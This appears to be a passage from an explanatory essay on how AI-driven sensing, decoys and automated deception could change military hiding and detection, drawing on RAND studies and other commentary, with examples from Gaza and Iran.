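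According to ScienceBlog, the RAND team also argues that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. With three sensors, for example, software has to decide which blips on the three screens belong to the same truck, and the number of possible matches grows rapidly as trucks and decoys are added. This is the weaker of RAND's two arguments, because a problem can be NP-hard even if only some cases are difficult. Approximate methods often give good answers to NP-hard problems, and an attacker needs only a good match, not the best possible one.

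AI can also help the side that is hiding. RAND's study describes "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, generate fake radio traffic, time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage and reveal some real forces to add to the confusion. RAND's *Military Deception* (2019), a commentary that War on the Rocks first published, describes how a defender can exploit an attacker's software for detecting faked signals by adding signs of fakery to its genuine signals, so that the attacker dismisses them.

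*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that Chinese troops already practise changing how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, feeding false data to an enemy's models and flooding its computers with noise. In an excerpt published as *Hyperwar*, Scharre expects AI to make hiding harder, and camouflage and decoys more valuable as a result.

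Nobody has yet published a test of automated deception against a capable enemy, so this reply is mostly theory too. Decoys also work badly against a drone that stays overhead, because its operator can watch the crew inflate them. Constant sensing would therefore weaken deception as well as hiding, at least above ground.

The RAND study makes a more confident prediction about local knowledge. Armies will keep letting local units decide how to carry out their orders, rather than have a highly capable AI at headquarters direct every squad, because those units know things that headquarters doesn't. AI would help both levels without removing that difference in knowledge.

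Defenders can get many of the same tools as their attackers. Grossman and Goldman argue that an army doesn't need the most advanced model, and note that smaller specialised models found some of the same software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos. Factories and satellite networks are much harder to copy than software, so a poor defender could have good software but very few machines to run it on.

Robots that enter tunnels would threaten defenders more than any of the other remedies, because they could get past rock, the only protection that better recognition doesn't overcome. But someone would still have to bring them to the entrance, and a collapsed entrance that traps launchers inside would also keep robots out. Inside, they would lose radio contact within a few bends unless they trailed a cable, and defenders could block the passage with doors, rubble or mines. In Gaza, where Israeli troops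 already stood above many of the tunnels, the robots could make a great difference. At Yazd, deep in central Iran, an attacker would first need a way to land them and keep them supplied.

Even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have, as the RAND paper points out, but it could collect more. It could design better sensors, build them in huge numbers and recruit people who know where the tunnels run, as Mossad did in Beirut. How quickly it could do this would depend on mines, factories and shipping as well as on how intelligent it was. A side with enough machines could post some at every tunnel mouth in Iran and leave them there for years. The defenders could then outlast that side only if its government or public became unwilling to bear the cost of keeping the machines there.
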